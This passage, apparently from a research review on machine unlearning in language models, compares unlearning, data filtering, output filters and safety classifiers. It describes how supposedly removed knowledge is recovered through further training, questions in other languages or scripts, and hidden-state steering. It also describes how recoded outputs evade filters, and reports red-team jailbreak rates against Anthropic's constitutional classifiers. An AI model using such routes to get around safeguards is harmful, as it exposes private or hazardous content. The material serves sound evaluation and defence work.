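Gradient ascent made the model about as harmless as at the start, but less helpful than before any training. RMU had the best separation of the four methods, but only half that of a model that had never seen the harmful answers. Even ordinary training to refuse harmful requests did better than unlearning. That comparison is not quite fair, because the refusal training used the harmful prompts, which were similar to the test questions. It also doesn't show that the model lost the ability to give harmful answers.

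In the Qwen-2.5 models, RMU's separation rose from 0.26 with 3 billion parameters to 0.53 with 32 billion. Kale and Harris had no 32-billion-parameter model trained only on the harmless half, so we can't tell how much of the gap remained. Which concepts a method could separate depended mostly on the model. For example, automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods in the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four in Llama.

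The benchmark may overstate how well these methods distinguish between uses. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 the harmless ones, so a model could have learned to tell them apart partly by style. The original Llama's low helpfulness score also suggests that the judge favoured answers like those in the training data. The benchmark leaves out the most dangerous subjects, where a developer might accept losing the whole concept.

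### Leaving the material out of training

The model trained only on the harmless half did best in that comparison because it had nothing to unlearn. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied this idea by filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the data used to train language models from scratch, without reducing general ability. In the largest test of how long the effect lasts, a model with 6.9 billion parameters needed up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens to learn what had been filtered out. By comparison, a few hundred steps can undo methods applied after training.

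Casper overstated the filtered model's resistance to further training when the study appeared. The University of Oxford (2025) quoted him as saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even with more training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of those long training runs would cost about $50 if the attacker already had suitable data.

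Their own study, which involved the UK AI Security Institute, used models that read proteins as strings of amino acids and learn by filling in hidden ones. They trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without proteins from viruses. In the largest model, the widest filters had these effects:

- The correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by 0.124 for viral proteins.
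- Predictions of which parts of a viral protein touch each other became 2.8 percentage points less precise, while those for other proteins improved by 0.6 points.
- The error in filling in hidden amino acids rose for viral proteins and stayed almost the same for others.

Larger models did not make up for the missing data. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation for mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. Filtering was therefore selective, although much of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models had learned best.

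Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing sequences. At every size, the models matched their unfiltered counterparts on average within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in the original training. The most expensive case cost between $47 and $79. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

This recovery differs from the return of a fact after RMU because the new training supplied the missing sequences. It shows that the filtered models could learn the sequences quickly, not that they already knew them. Even a filter that keeps out all of the content may not be durable. How much protection it gives depends on how hard the missing data is to find, and most viral protein sequences are public.

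A filter also has to cover every stage of training. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) took an image classifier that had already learned from a large general collection of pictures and retrained it on a smaller set without any birds. It then never identified a bird correctly. When they inserted bird features from the original classifier into a middle layer, accuracy on birds rose to as much as 99.6%. The test made recovery easier by supplying these features at ten times the original difference, but the later layers could evidently still use them. After a method that reset layers of the network, the same insertion had no effect.

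### Why an ability can return without the missing material

Further training on related material can restore unlearned content. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* describes unlearned models that produced harmful knowledge about bioweapons after training on public medical articles. A model also recited passages from the Harry Potter books word for word after training on general encyclopedia text about Harry Potter. The encyclopedia text didn't contain those passages, so they must have remained in the model's weights.

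A filtered model has no such store, but it can still gain some of the ability from the data that remains. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model on measured effects of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before the same training. On a separate set of viral tests, it closed 33% of the gap. The training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also reports that linear probes could extract potentially dangerous information from the hidden states of biological models despite filtering.

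Models can infer some kinds of knowledge from related data better than others. Filtering had less effect on predictions of whether a mutation makes a viral protein unstable than on predictions of how it affects the virus's fitness. Stability depends largely on physical principles that apply to all proteins. By contrast, the models needed sequences from a particular viral family to predict its amino acids well. Individual facts are an extreme case. A model that never saw a stranger's phone number can at best guess it, because the number can't be worked out from general knowledge. A skill such as finding flaws in software overlaps with many other skills that a model's developer wants to keep.

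A filter might achieve little against such a skill. Suppose a model scores 30% on a hacking test. Its successor would score 90% without filtering, but the developer removes material on cyberattacks from its training data, and it scores 80%. The filter has doubled the share of tasks that the new model fails, from 10% to 20%, but cancelled only a sixth of its improvement over the old one. Some of the remaining ability could come from attack material that the filter missed, but a model good at programming and at finding errors in code would already have much of what it needs to break into a computer.

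## Unlearned models questioned in other languages and scripts

Few developers can afford to retrain a model whenever someone asks them to remove a fact, so they usually train the existing model to unlearn it, often with examples in English, but users can still ask about it in Hindi. Translation is a strong test of unlearning because it keeps the content of a question and changes nearly every token. In German, "Which instrument made Paganini famous?" becomes "Welches Instrument machte Paganini berühmt?", and the answer changes from "violin" to "Geige". Training that lowers the probability of "violin" doesn't target "Geige", so the German answer becomes less likely only if the model processes the two words in a similar way.

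A wrong answer in German is hard to interpret, because the model may never have been able to state the fact in that language. An evaluator needs to know how well the model answered in German before unlearning, and how well a model that never learned the fact would answer.

### Measuring what is left

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, translated TOFU's questions about invented authors into 174 combinations of language and script. They took a small model from each of three families (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3) and trained a separate copy on the facts in each of 27 languages, which gave 81 models. They then made each model unlearn a tenth of the authors in the same language, using SimNPO, gradient difference and RMU in turn.

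Their measure is the likelihood of the right answer, averaged per token so that long answers don't exaggerate a change. Let $p_{FT}$ be this likelihood in the model that learned about all the authors, $p_O$ in a model that never learned about the ones to be forgotten, and $p_U$ in the unlearned model. Residual access is

$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

and removal is $1 - R$. Suppose the likelihood of an answer is 0.60 after learning, 0.10 without learning and 0.25 after unlearning. Then $R$ is 0.15/0.50, or 30%, and the method has removed 70% of the access.

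Skow and colleagues stopped each training run at the first checkpoint where removal in the training language reached 95%. Otherwise, a method that trained for longer could seem to transfer better only because it had done more damage, and a method that had barely begun training could seem harmless.

### One language unlearned, 173 others tested

The table gives averages over the models. The last two rows are for questions and answers that are both in another language.

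| Measure | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal in the training language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removal with only the question translated | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removal with question and answer translated | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages at least 90% cleared | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

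The models had learned the facts much less well in the other languages. Learning raised the likelihood of the right answer by 0.82 in the language used for teaching, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by just 0.09 when the answer was too. Half of the access in a distant language can therefore amount to little knowledge. But the models had learned the facts well enough in some languages for a leak to matter, and SimNPO cleared fewer than a third of the languages.

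A removal above 100% means that the right answer became less likely than in a model that had never learned it. Losing the facts would give only 100%, so the training must have either suppressed the right answers further, as in the models of Yang and colleagues that scored below chance, or damaged the model's ability to use the language. In an average, removal above 100% in one language can also hide incomplete removal in another. Gradient difference removed 110.5% on average, but about a quarter of the access remained in its worst language.

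RMU transferred least, even though it scrambles hidden states, which Körner and colleagues found can represent a word's meaning apart from any one language. It did about as well as SimNPO when only the question was in another language, but much worse when the answer was too. RMU may have learned to scramble hidden states mainly for text in the training language. The evaluator measures likelihood by feeding in the right answer token by token, so an answer in the training language could trigger the scrambling even after a foreign question. Skow and colleagues did not test this explanation. Changing the hidden states for a set of texts does not guarantee a change to the concept behind them.

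The language in which a model kept the most access to the unlearned knowledge was sometimes a widely spoken one. For RMU, it was Russian in 27 of 70 models and English in ten. For the other two methods, no language ranked worst in more than five models. An evaluator who checks only a few languages could easily miss one in which the knowledge is still accessible.

### The same Hindi question in two scripts

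Changing the script is an even cleaner test than translation, because the words stay the same. Skow and colleagues asked in Hindi which genre the invented author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in. They had made the model unlearn such facts using questions in Latin letters and answers in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. Unlearning lowered the likelihood of the right answer from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari.

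The first drop is more than 99.8%, and the second is 3%. The right answer was in Devanagari both times, so the model could still produce its tokens. The training had made the answer very unlikely after one spelling of the question but left it almost certain after the other. Banning the answer's tokens would have blocked it in both cases.

This example was chosen for illustration, but the pattern held across 16 training runs and 318 facts, including runs that unlearned with Devanagari questions. Testing in the script used for unlearning lowered the likelihood by a further factor of about 420 for SimNPO and 3,900 for RMU, compared with testing in the other script. All runs had the same number of training steps rather than stopping at the same level of forgetting. The Latin-script questions also used the accents of a formal transcription ("Mujhē batāiē"), which people rarely type, so an informal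 spelling would be a third form to test.

In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) found that script had a similar effect after unlearning in English. Their method, UNLEARN, looks for the directions in the weights that encode the unwanted facts and removes them. They counted a TOFU forget quality score above 0.1 as a pass. Llama 3 scored 0.257 in English, 0.197 in Spanish and 0.174 for Hindi in Latin letters, but only 0.040 for Hindi in Devanagari. Aya 23 scored 0.153 for Chinese in Latin letters, but only 0.046 for Chinese in characters.

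These scores don't measure how much the model still knew. Lizzo and Heck also report that most other methods failed in languages not used in training. But in Llama 3, none of the six other methods passed the test even when both training and testing were in English, so their failure in Spanish may have had little to do with language.

### How far forgetting spreads

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, studied which languages unlearning spreads between. They taught models about the TOFU authors in one of five languages, then trained them to say "I don't know" about two of the authors, in each of the five languages in turn. For Qwen2.5-7B taught in German, unlearning in English lowered the score on German questions from 90 to 49, while unlearning in Chinese lowered it only to 87. They conclude that a shared script and a shared language family both help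 unlearning spread. Unlearning in English also lowered the score for Turkish, which shares English's script but not its family, from 99 to 44.

The model taught in Turkish had scored only 11 on the English questions, yet unlearning in English removed more than half of its Turkish score. A second experiment suggests why. Xiang and colleagues put German questions to a model taught in English, and its score rose by 61 points when they told it to answer in English instead of German. The model could evidently process the German questions and retrieve the facts, but couldn't express them in German. An evaluator who accepts answers only in the language of the question can therefore mistake a problem with expression for forgetting.

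In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught Aya-Expanse-8B the same facts in ten languages, then made it unlearn those about two authors in one language at a time. They describe forgetting as mostly confined to the language of unlearning, but some effects in other languages were large. With one method, unlearning in Russian cut the probability of the right answers in English to 20% of its earlier value, and unlearning in English cut the probability in Russian to 38%. Unlearning in Farsi cut it to 31% in Arabic, but unlearning in Arabic had hardly any effect in Farsi.

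Similar sentence structure predicted transfer better than the other linguistic factors examined, but with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40, it accounts for only 12% to 16% of the variation.

One of their examples concerns Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an invented winner of the Prix Goncourt. After unlearning in English, the model named a made-up award when asked in English but gave the correct prize when asked in French. After unlearning in French, it gave the correct prize in neither language, but its French answer only repeated part of the author's name over and over. Some of the apparent transfer between languages may therefore be general damage to the model.

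Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested for such damage by pairing each target fact with a similar fact that the model should keep. A fact about Hurricane Helene, for example, might be paired with one about Hurricane Milton. They chose events that happened after Llama-3.1-8B was released, taught the model about them in ten languages, and then made it unlearn the target facts in one language at a time. The table shows how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones, measured by a version of ROUGE.

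| Model | Target facts, training language | Target facts, other languages | Paired facts, training language | Paired facts, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before unlearning | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| never taught the targets | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| gradient difference | 0.074 | 0.144 | 0.231 | 0.214 |
| NPO | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.739 | 0.391 |
| SimNPO | 0.147 | 0.164 | 0.779 | 0.433 |

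Shao and colleagues call the forgetting incomplete because scores on the target facts were higher in the other languages than in the training language. But the scores in the other languages were also lower than those of the model that had never learned the facts. By the formula for residual access, NPO removed 117% of the access in those languages. It also cut the score for the paired facts by almost half in the other languages but barely changed it in the training language. An evaluator who checked for side effects only in the training language would have missed most of the damage.

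The averages also hide large gaps between languages. After unlearning by gradient difference in Bengali, the score for the target facts was still 0.519 in English, whereas after unlearning in English, it was 0.009 in Bengali.

Shao and colleagues also tested the opposite aim, making a model forget a fact in one language while keeping it in the other nine. They present this as a test of control over unlearning, since there is no obvious retrained model to compare against. The score in the other languages started at 0.807 and fell to 0.179 or less with all six methods, so methods that had leaked facts in one experiment caused forgetting in far too many languages in another. The amount of training may explain part of the difference from *Multilingual Amnesia*, which targeted only 40 questions, while this benchmark has 800 target facts across its two aims.

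Unlearning spread more evenly across languages for stereotypes than for facts. Farashah and colleagues trained Aya in English to choose "Unknown" in multiple-choice questions that invited a national stereotype, such as which of several people is wealthy. It then chose the stereotype less often in all ten languages. The model may have learned a general way to answer such questions in any language, which would not require it to lose the association between the nationality and wealth.

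### One stored fact or several copies

A fact that survives in French after unlearning in English might be a separate copy. If a model was trained on text about Stephen King in both languages, it may have stored his birth year twice, and unlearning could have erased the English copy without touching the French one. That would be removal, though only of one copy. If the model instead stored the year once and can still give it in French, unlearning would have only suppressed it in English.

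*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reports some neurons that store facts independently of language, and cases where different neurons store the same fact. *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons* (2024) reports neurons that respond to the same facts in English and Chinese, mostly in the middle layers and the last layer.

Researchers can tell the explanations apart by teaching a model a fact in only one language, so it can't learn a second copy from a translation. Skow and colleagues did this with their 81 models, and RMU still left an average of 36.5% of the access in other languages. Separate copies can't easily explain that, but they could still explain the leaks in *Multilingual Amnesia*, where the model had learned every fact in ten languages.

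Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, combine the two situations in one benchmark. They teach and unlearn facts in eight languages and hold out Afrikaans and Spanish for testing. Of the facts that a model no longer gives in one language, they count how many it still gives in another. If separate copies were the main cause of leaks, more facts should survive in the eight languages than in the other two. The comparison has to account for how well the model knew the facts in each language before unlearning.

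Another test is to try to restore the fact in the language where the model unlearned it. If the training erased the only copy, no change to the hidden states should bring it back. Xiang and colleagues first unlearned a different set of authors in English and measured how this shifted the hidden states at each layer. They then subtracted that shift, $g$, from the hidden states of the model that had unlearned the original two authors:

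$$h' = h - \alpha \lVert h \rVert g$$

The direction $g$ came from questions about other people, so it did not supply the missing facts. Applying it still recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma-2-9B, while random directions of the same size recovered much less. The direction came from English questions but also restored answers in other languages, so the languages shared at least part of the suppression. Xiang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by testing it on the forgotten facts, so these figures are an upper limit on what an attacker could recover this way.

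They also compared the hidden states for English questions with those for the translations, layer by layer. Unlearning barely changed the similarity in the early and middle layers. Most of the change came in the late layers, where the model prepares its output. This fits the idea that the model still finds the fact and the training interferes with its expression. But the evidence is mixed, because in another of their analyses, the hidden states for Chinese questions already differed clearly from those before unlearning by layer 10.

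Lizzo and Heck tested more directly how a model stores facts across languages. They divided the weight directions that UNLEARN found into a part shared by all languages and a remainder for each language. Removing the shared part made the model pass the forgetting test in every language, while removing one language's remainder made it pass only in that language. If the model stored each fact entirely separately for each language, there would be no shared part to remove. The result suggests that the model has a common store of facts, along with smaller parts it needs to reach or express them in each language.

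All of these experiments used facts that researchers had added to an already trained model. A model might store a famous person's birth year differently after reading it thousands of times in dozens of languages, and Xiang and colleagues caution that unlearning may affect such facts differently. To test for separate copies of such a fact, researchers would need to know which languages it appeared in within the training data.

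### Unlearning in every language

The obvious remedy is to translate the forget set and unlearn in every language. Skow and colleagues tried this with nine models that had each learned the facts in six languages. The table shows how the models answered in all six languages after unlearning with SimNPO. The last column shows the average drop in the likelihood of answers the models should have kept.

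| Languages used for unlearning | Complete answers still given | Gibberish | Loss on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| best set of three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| all six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Unlearning in all six languages reduced the leaks by three quarters but made gibberish more than five times as common. The loss on other facts hardly changed. The models still gave about one in seven answers in full, although the training had covered every language in the test. Unlearning in the best set of three languages worked nearly as well and did less damage, but the researchers could identify that set only after trying the alternatives.

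The choice of training languages matters a good deal. One group contained English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili, which can form 20 sets of three. In the languages left out of training, the worst set left about twice as much access as the best. Combining the three languages that work best on their own does not reliably produce a good set, since they may all affect the same other languages.

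Skow and colleagues therefore developed COVER, which picks the languages before unlearning begins. It needs only harmless questions and their translations. For a question $i$ in language $s$, COVER measures how similar the model's hidden states are to those for the same question in language $t$, and subtracts the similarity to the closest different question in $t$. The average over all questions is

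$$M_{s \to t} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Bigl[\mathrm{sim}(i_s, i_t) - \max_{j \neq i}\,\mathrm{sim}(i_s, j_t)\Bigr]$$

A high value means that the model represents a question and its translation as more alike than two different questions. For each language left out of training, COVER takes the highest value that any language in the set achieves, then averages these:

$$F(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\max_{s \in S} M_{s \to t}$$

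where $S$ is the set of training languages and $T$ the languages left out. The simple version chooses the set with the highest $F$. The full version adds related measures, such as the value for the worst-covered language, and learns from earlier unlearning runs how to weight them. On new sets of facts, it chose the same languages as the simple version for Aya and Qwen.

Compared with the average set of three languages, COVER reduced the access left in the other languages by 7.8% to 27.3%. The largest reduction was for Aya, from 39.2% to 28.5%. In a more varied group of languages, Llama's share of complete answers in all six was 25.7% with COVER and 32.4% with the three individually strongest languages. The gains were smaller for real news articles with human translations. When the prompts came from the start of an article, COVER reduced the remaining access by 6.1% in Aya and 2.6% in Qwen.

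## What a developer can guarantee about content

Even with well-chosen training languages, unlearning left some of the facts retrievable in other languages, so a developer could not promise that users would never get them. Narrower promises are easier to keep. Suppose a violinist asks a company to keep her private phone number out of its chatbot. The company could promise that the digits will never appear in a reply, that no reply will convey the number in any form, or that the model does not contain it. Each promise needs different evidence, and keeping one doesn't guarantee the others.

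### Keeping a string out of every reply

A developer can prove that a particular string, such as a number, never appears in the output by having a program check the text before the user sees it. The program compares characters instead of tokens, so it works however the model splits the number. While the model writes, the program holds back any digits that could be the start of the number and releases them once the next character rules out a match. If a digit completes the number, the program stops the reply or makes the model try again. No prompt can get around this check, because it doesn't depend on the model. Memorisation-free decoding gives the same kind of guarantee for the runs of tokens that it stores.

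The developer still has to decide which strings to ban. For instance, the program will miss a number written out in words unless the developer adds that version. The guarantee also covers only a service the developer runs. A model with public weights can't apply a filter by itself, as Bogen and colleagues point out, so whoever runs it has to add one. Training the ban into the weights doesn't give the same guarantee, since even FTPO let some banned patterns through.

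### Why checking outputs can't enforce a ban on meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish rules about strings, such as a list of banned slurs, from rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for crimes. They argue that no program can perfectly enforce a rule about meaning by checking a model's outputs.

Glukhov and colleagues base part of their argument on Rice's theorem, from 1953. By this theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it behaves that way. So no filter can tell in every case whether a program written by a language model would behave acceptably. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but malware is hard to detect on real computers too. A filter could reject every program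 it can't verify, which would be safe but would block many harmless ones.

Their main theorem does not need unlimited memory. Let $\Sigma^n$ be the set of all strings of up to $n$ tokens, and let $P$ be the set of strings that a check permits. The theorem assumes that:

- the model can apply any reversible recoding $g$ that a user describes to its own output;
- if the check forbids a text $x$, it must also forbid $g(x)$ whenever the reader can reverse $g$;
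- the check doesn't know which recodings the reader can reverse.

It follows that $P$ is either empty or the whole of $\Sigma^n$, so the check must forbid everything or permit everything.

To prove this, suppose the check permits $a$, "It may rain on Tuesday", and forbids $b$, the violinist's number. Let $g$ swap $a$ and $b$ and leave every other string unchanged. Then $a = g(b)$, so the string alone doesn't determine whether $a$ is a weather forecast or the number in recoded form. Since the reader may know $g$, the check must forbid $a$, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any permitted string, provided the check forbids at least one.

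In this version, the user must already know the number to set up the swap, so the forecast could at most confirm it. To learn something new, a user needs a recoding that works on texts they haven't seen, and the model has to apply it without mistakes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a model can lose this way. They disguised science questions and had Claude Opus 4 disguise its answers. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, fell from 74.2% to 49% with one technique and to 32.3% with another. Newer models probably lose less, and Glukhov and colleagues note that a model with a code interpreter could recode text reliably.

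Most users aren't trying to get around a check. If they ask in plain English and read the answer as written, a check that can interpret English can protect them, and the theorem doesn't apply. A check can also catch many accidental recodings. When a ban on "online" led a model to write "онлайн", any check that could interpret Russian would have recognised the word.

Limiting the choice of replies helps, but limiting their length doesn't, because the theorem already holds for any fixed $n$. If a developer approves 1,024 replies in advance, each can carry at most $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits of information, while a random ten-digit number contains about 33. No single reply could convey the whole number, but several together might. Glukhov and colleagues point out that checking each reply separately can't control what a user assembles from many. A developer could approve every possible combination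 of requests and replies, but the model would then be little more than a lookup table.

The theorem doesn't cover checks that read the prompt together with the reply. A user who describes a recoding in the prompt also reveals it to such a check. But *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that reading both is not always enough. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, messages that someone can encode quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation. Under that assumption, every language model has a counterpart, about equally fast, whose outputs are harmful by some definition, and no efficient filter can tell them from the original model's outputs. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that some of the models they construct are contrived. Their proofs rule out a filter that works for every conceivable model,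 but don't show how often filters fail for the models people use.

### Classifiers that judge meaning

A classifier based on meaning can catch paraphrases, translations and descriptions that a string search would miss. Anthropic trains such classifiers on synthetic examples of what a written set of rules permits and forbids, and its tests of them concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that about 16% of a sample of attack prompts succeeded against a model without safety training, and 14% against one trained to be harmless. A classifier for prompts reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding one for replies reduced it to 0.5%.

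The newer system, from Cunningham and colleagues, judges each reply in the context of its prompt. A linear probe reads the hidden states of all layers while the model writes. When its score exceeds a threshold, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines their two logits:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The theorem of Glukhov and colleagues doesn't apply to the probe, because the probe uses hidden states. Running it takes almost no extra compute, since the model computes those states anyway. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system marked 0.05% of requests for refusal. That figure includes any correct refusals as well as mistaken ones.

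Hired testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, defined as a technique that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. That is 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation of classifiers, where testers found 13 in 695,000. But one success is too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.028 per thousand, so the apparent improvement could be chance.

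Such a rate also depends on who attacks and how hard they try. None of the hired testers found a technique that worked on all eight questions against an intermediate version of the system. Experts outside the programme did find such techniques, with considerable effort and automated tools. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that, for every system it tested, it found a technique that works across many kinds of harmful request. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. A developer can use these measurements to show that extraction has become harder, but not that it is impossible.

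A classifier can also conflict with a promise to remove content. Bogen and colleagues explain that a classifier can recognise Spiderman in a picture only if it has learned what he looks like. A company might retrain its main model without Spiderman and still have to keep information about him in the classifier. If the violinist wants the company to delete her number, she may object to its keeping a copy to block it.

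### Showing that content is not in a model

The strongest evidence that a model does not contain the violinist's number is that the developer trained it from scratch on data without the number. If no copy or clue remains in the data, an attacker can only guess the digits. Most other content is easier to infer from related material, and developers struggle to find every copy of a text in a large training set.

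A developer can get the same guarantee with less computation than full retraining, for example by dividing the data among separately trained parts of a model and retraining only the parts that used the deleted records. The developer has to plan for this before training, so it can't help with an existing model such as Llama 3.

A weaker guarantee allows a small difference from a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues give the usual definition, which borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what outsiders can learn about individual records. For every set $S$ of possible models,

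$$\Pr[\theta_u \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta^* \in S] + \delta$$

where $\theta_u$ is the unlearned model and $\theta^*$ the retrained one, and the same must hold with the two swapped. The probabilities come from the randomness in training. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, an attack that extracts the number from 1% of retrained models can succeed on at most about 1.1% of unlearned ones. When the definition applies to the weights themselves, this limit also covers probes and further training, because an attacker can only work with those weights. But proofs of this kind exist mainly for simpler models than language models, and Ren and colleagues find no theory that guarantees removal by gradient ascent.

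### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "unlearning" for methods that aim to match a retrained model, so they class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression. Ren and colleagues class both as methods intended for removal. A reader who sees only the word "unlearned" therefore can't tell what a developer is promising.

The WMDP benchmark measures how much ability a model has lost on hazardous subjects and doesn't specify any training data to remove. Low accuracy on it can show that the model has become less useful to an attacker, but not that it resembles a model trained without particular texts.

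Yoon and colleagues consider the objection that stopping a model from answering is enough, since the main risk is that users see the content. They agree that this is often true when the only aim is to control outputs. Another objection is that retraining a large model costs too much. They reply that a developer can retrain a smaller model or repeat only the last stage of training, and disclose this. They would also accept terms like "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" if each came with its own standard of evidence.

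Ren and colleagues defend suppression more strongly, arguing that commercial developers may reasonably prefer it to removal if it meets their practical needs. Ren and colleagues still consider removal an important research goal. The two groups disagree less than the labels suggest, since both accept suppression as a legitimate aim and neither treats it as evidence of removal.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* matches its three levels to different threats. It considers behavioural suppression enough against word-for-word copying of protected texts, and asks for weakened internal representations for memorised personal data. It requires true forgetting for hazardous knowledge and for backdoors, which are harmful responses that someone has planted in the training data.

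These minimum levels are questionable in some cases. If the weights are public, a weakened representation may still reveal most of a phone number. Even true forgetting may not keep hazardous knowledge from an attacker who can train the model again, as Maiwald and colleagues did with little compute on their filtered protein models.

### What the law may require

The law sometimes requires only suppression. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on a person's right to have Google remove search results about them. Google had to remove the links from its European versions and "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" access from within the EU. It did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data.

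A request to delete training data can have a different purpose. If the violinist objects that a company trained on her data without consent, hiding her number doesn't address her complaint. Retraining without her data might, even if the model could still infer things about her from other people's data. Bogen and colleagues say that lawyers and researchers still disagree about how the right to erasure in the EU's data protection law applies to trained models.

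Copyright compliance is also hard to guarantee, because US courts ask whether two works are substantially similar, which no formula can settle. The image model CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, yet it can produce recognisable images of Mickey Mouse, probably because the character appears in people's holiday photographs. A filter broad enough to block every picture of Mickey Mouse would also block lawful parodies.

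Bogen and colleagues therefore recommend that courts and regulators expect reasonable best efforts instead of perfect results. A regulator could ask how much work it takes to extract suppressed content, which Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure. But a low rate of successful attacks would not satisfy a law that required a company to remove particular training data.

### Auditing a deletion

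A common audit tests whether a model treats deleted records differently from records it has never seen. Auditors usually report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen deleted record scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores can't separate the two groups, and many researchers take this as a sign of forgetting.

In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) show that testing deletion by comparing deleted records with unseen ones can be misleading. They trained a small Qwen model further on book excerpts, then repeated the training without the records to be deleted. Because this second run used neither set of records, the retrained model should have scored about 0.5, but it scored 0.257. When they chose the unseen records from the same pool as the deleted ones, the score rose to 0.523. The original test had evidently detected a difference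 between two collections of text.

Their audit therefore starts by checking that a retrained model scores between 0.45 and 0.55. An unlearned model must then score in the same range, and its loss, which measures how improbable it finds a text, must change mainly for the deleted records. For a set of records $D$, they calculate

$$T(D) = \frac{L_u(D) - L_0(D)}{L_r(F) - L_0(F)}$$

where $F$ is the set of deleted records and $L_0$, $L_u$ and $L_r$ are the losses before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining. The result must be at least 0.5 for the deleted records and between −0.2 and 0.2 for the retained ones. Suppose the loss on deleted records is 2.0 before unlearning, 2.4 after it and 2.5 after retraining. Then $T(F)$ is 0.8, which passes. If the loss on retained records also rises from 2.0 to 2.2, their result is 0.4, and the model fails.

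The audit also limits the rise in perplexity on retained and new text to 10%. None of the tested versions of three unlearning methods met every condition on the pairing of model and data where the retrained model passed the initial check. Some badly damaged models would have passed a check of the AUC alone. The audit applies only to records added in further training, where it is feasible to retrain a model for comparison.

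Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, want a company to be able to show a user that it has acted on a deletion request. For an answer $y$ with $n$ tokens to a question $x$, they measure how much less likely the answer has become:

$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl[\log p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_u(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr]$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model and $p_u$ is the unlearned one. The paper calls a method auditable if $G$ clearly separates the deleted answers from the retained ones. None of eleven methods was auditable while also forgetting the deleted data, keeping other knowledge and hiding from outsiders which data the company had deleted.

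Their solution is to train the unlearned model until the gap is wide enough, then use that model to screen answers drafted by the original model. If a draft's gap is too large, the system rejects it, bans its content words and drafts another. The original model is therefore still part of the product. The audit shows only that the two models assign different probabilities. An ordinary token ban could pass this audit, because if the banned tokens occur only in the deleted answers, $G$ becomes enormous for those answers and stays close to zero for the rest.

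In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) examined internal representations to separate the information an unlearned model had lost from the information it still shared with the original. They found that much of the supposedly forgotten information remained even when standard scores looked good.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

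The table lists the least evidence a developer should have before making each claim.

| Claim | Minimum tests | Methods that can support it |
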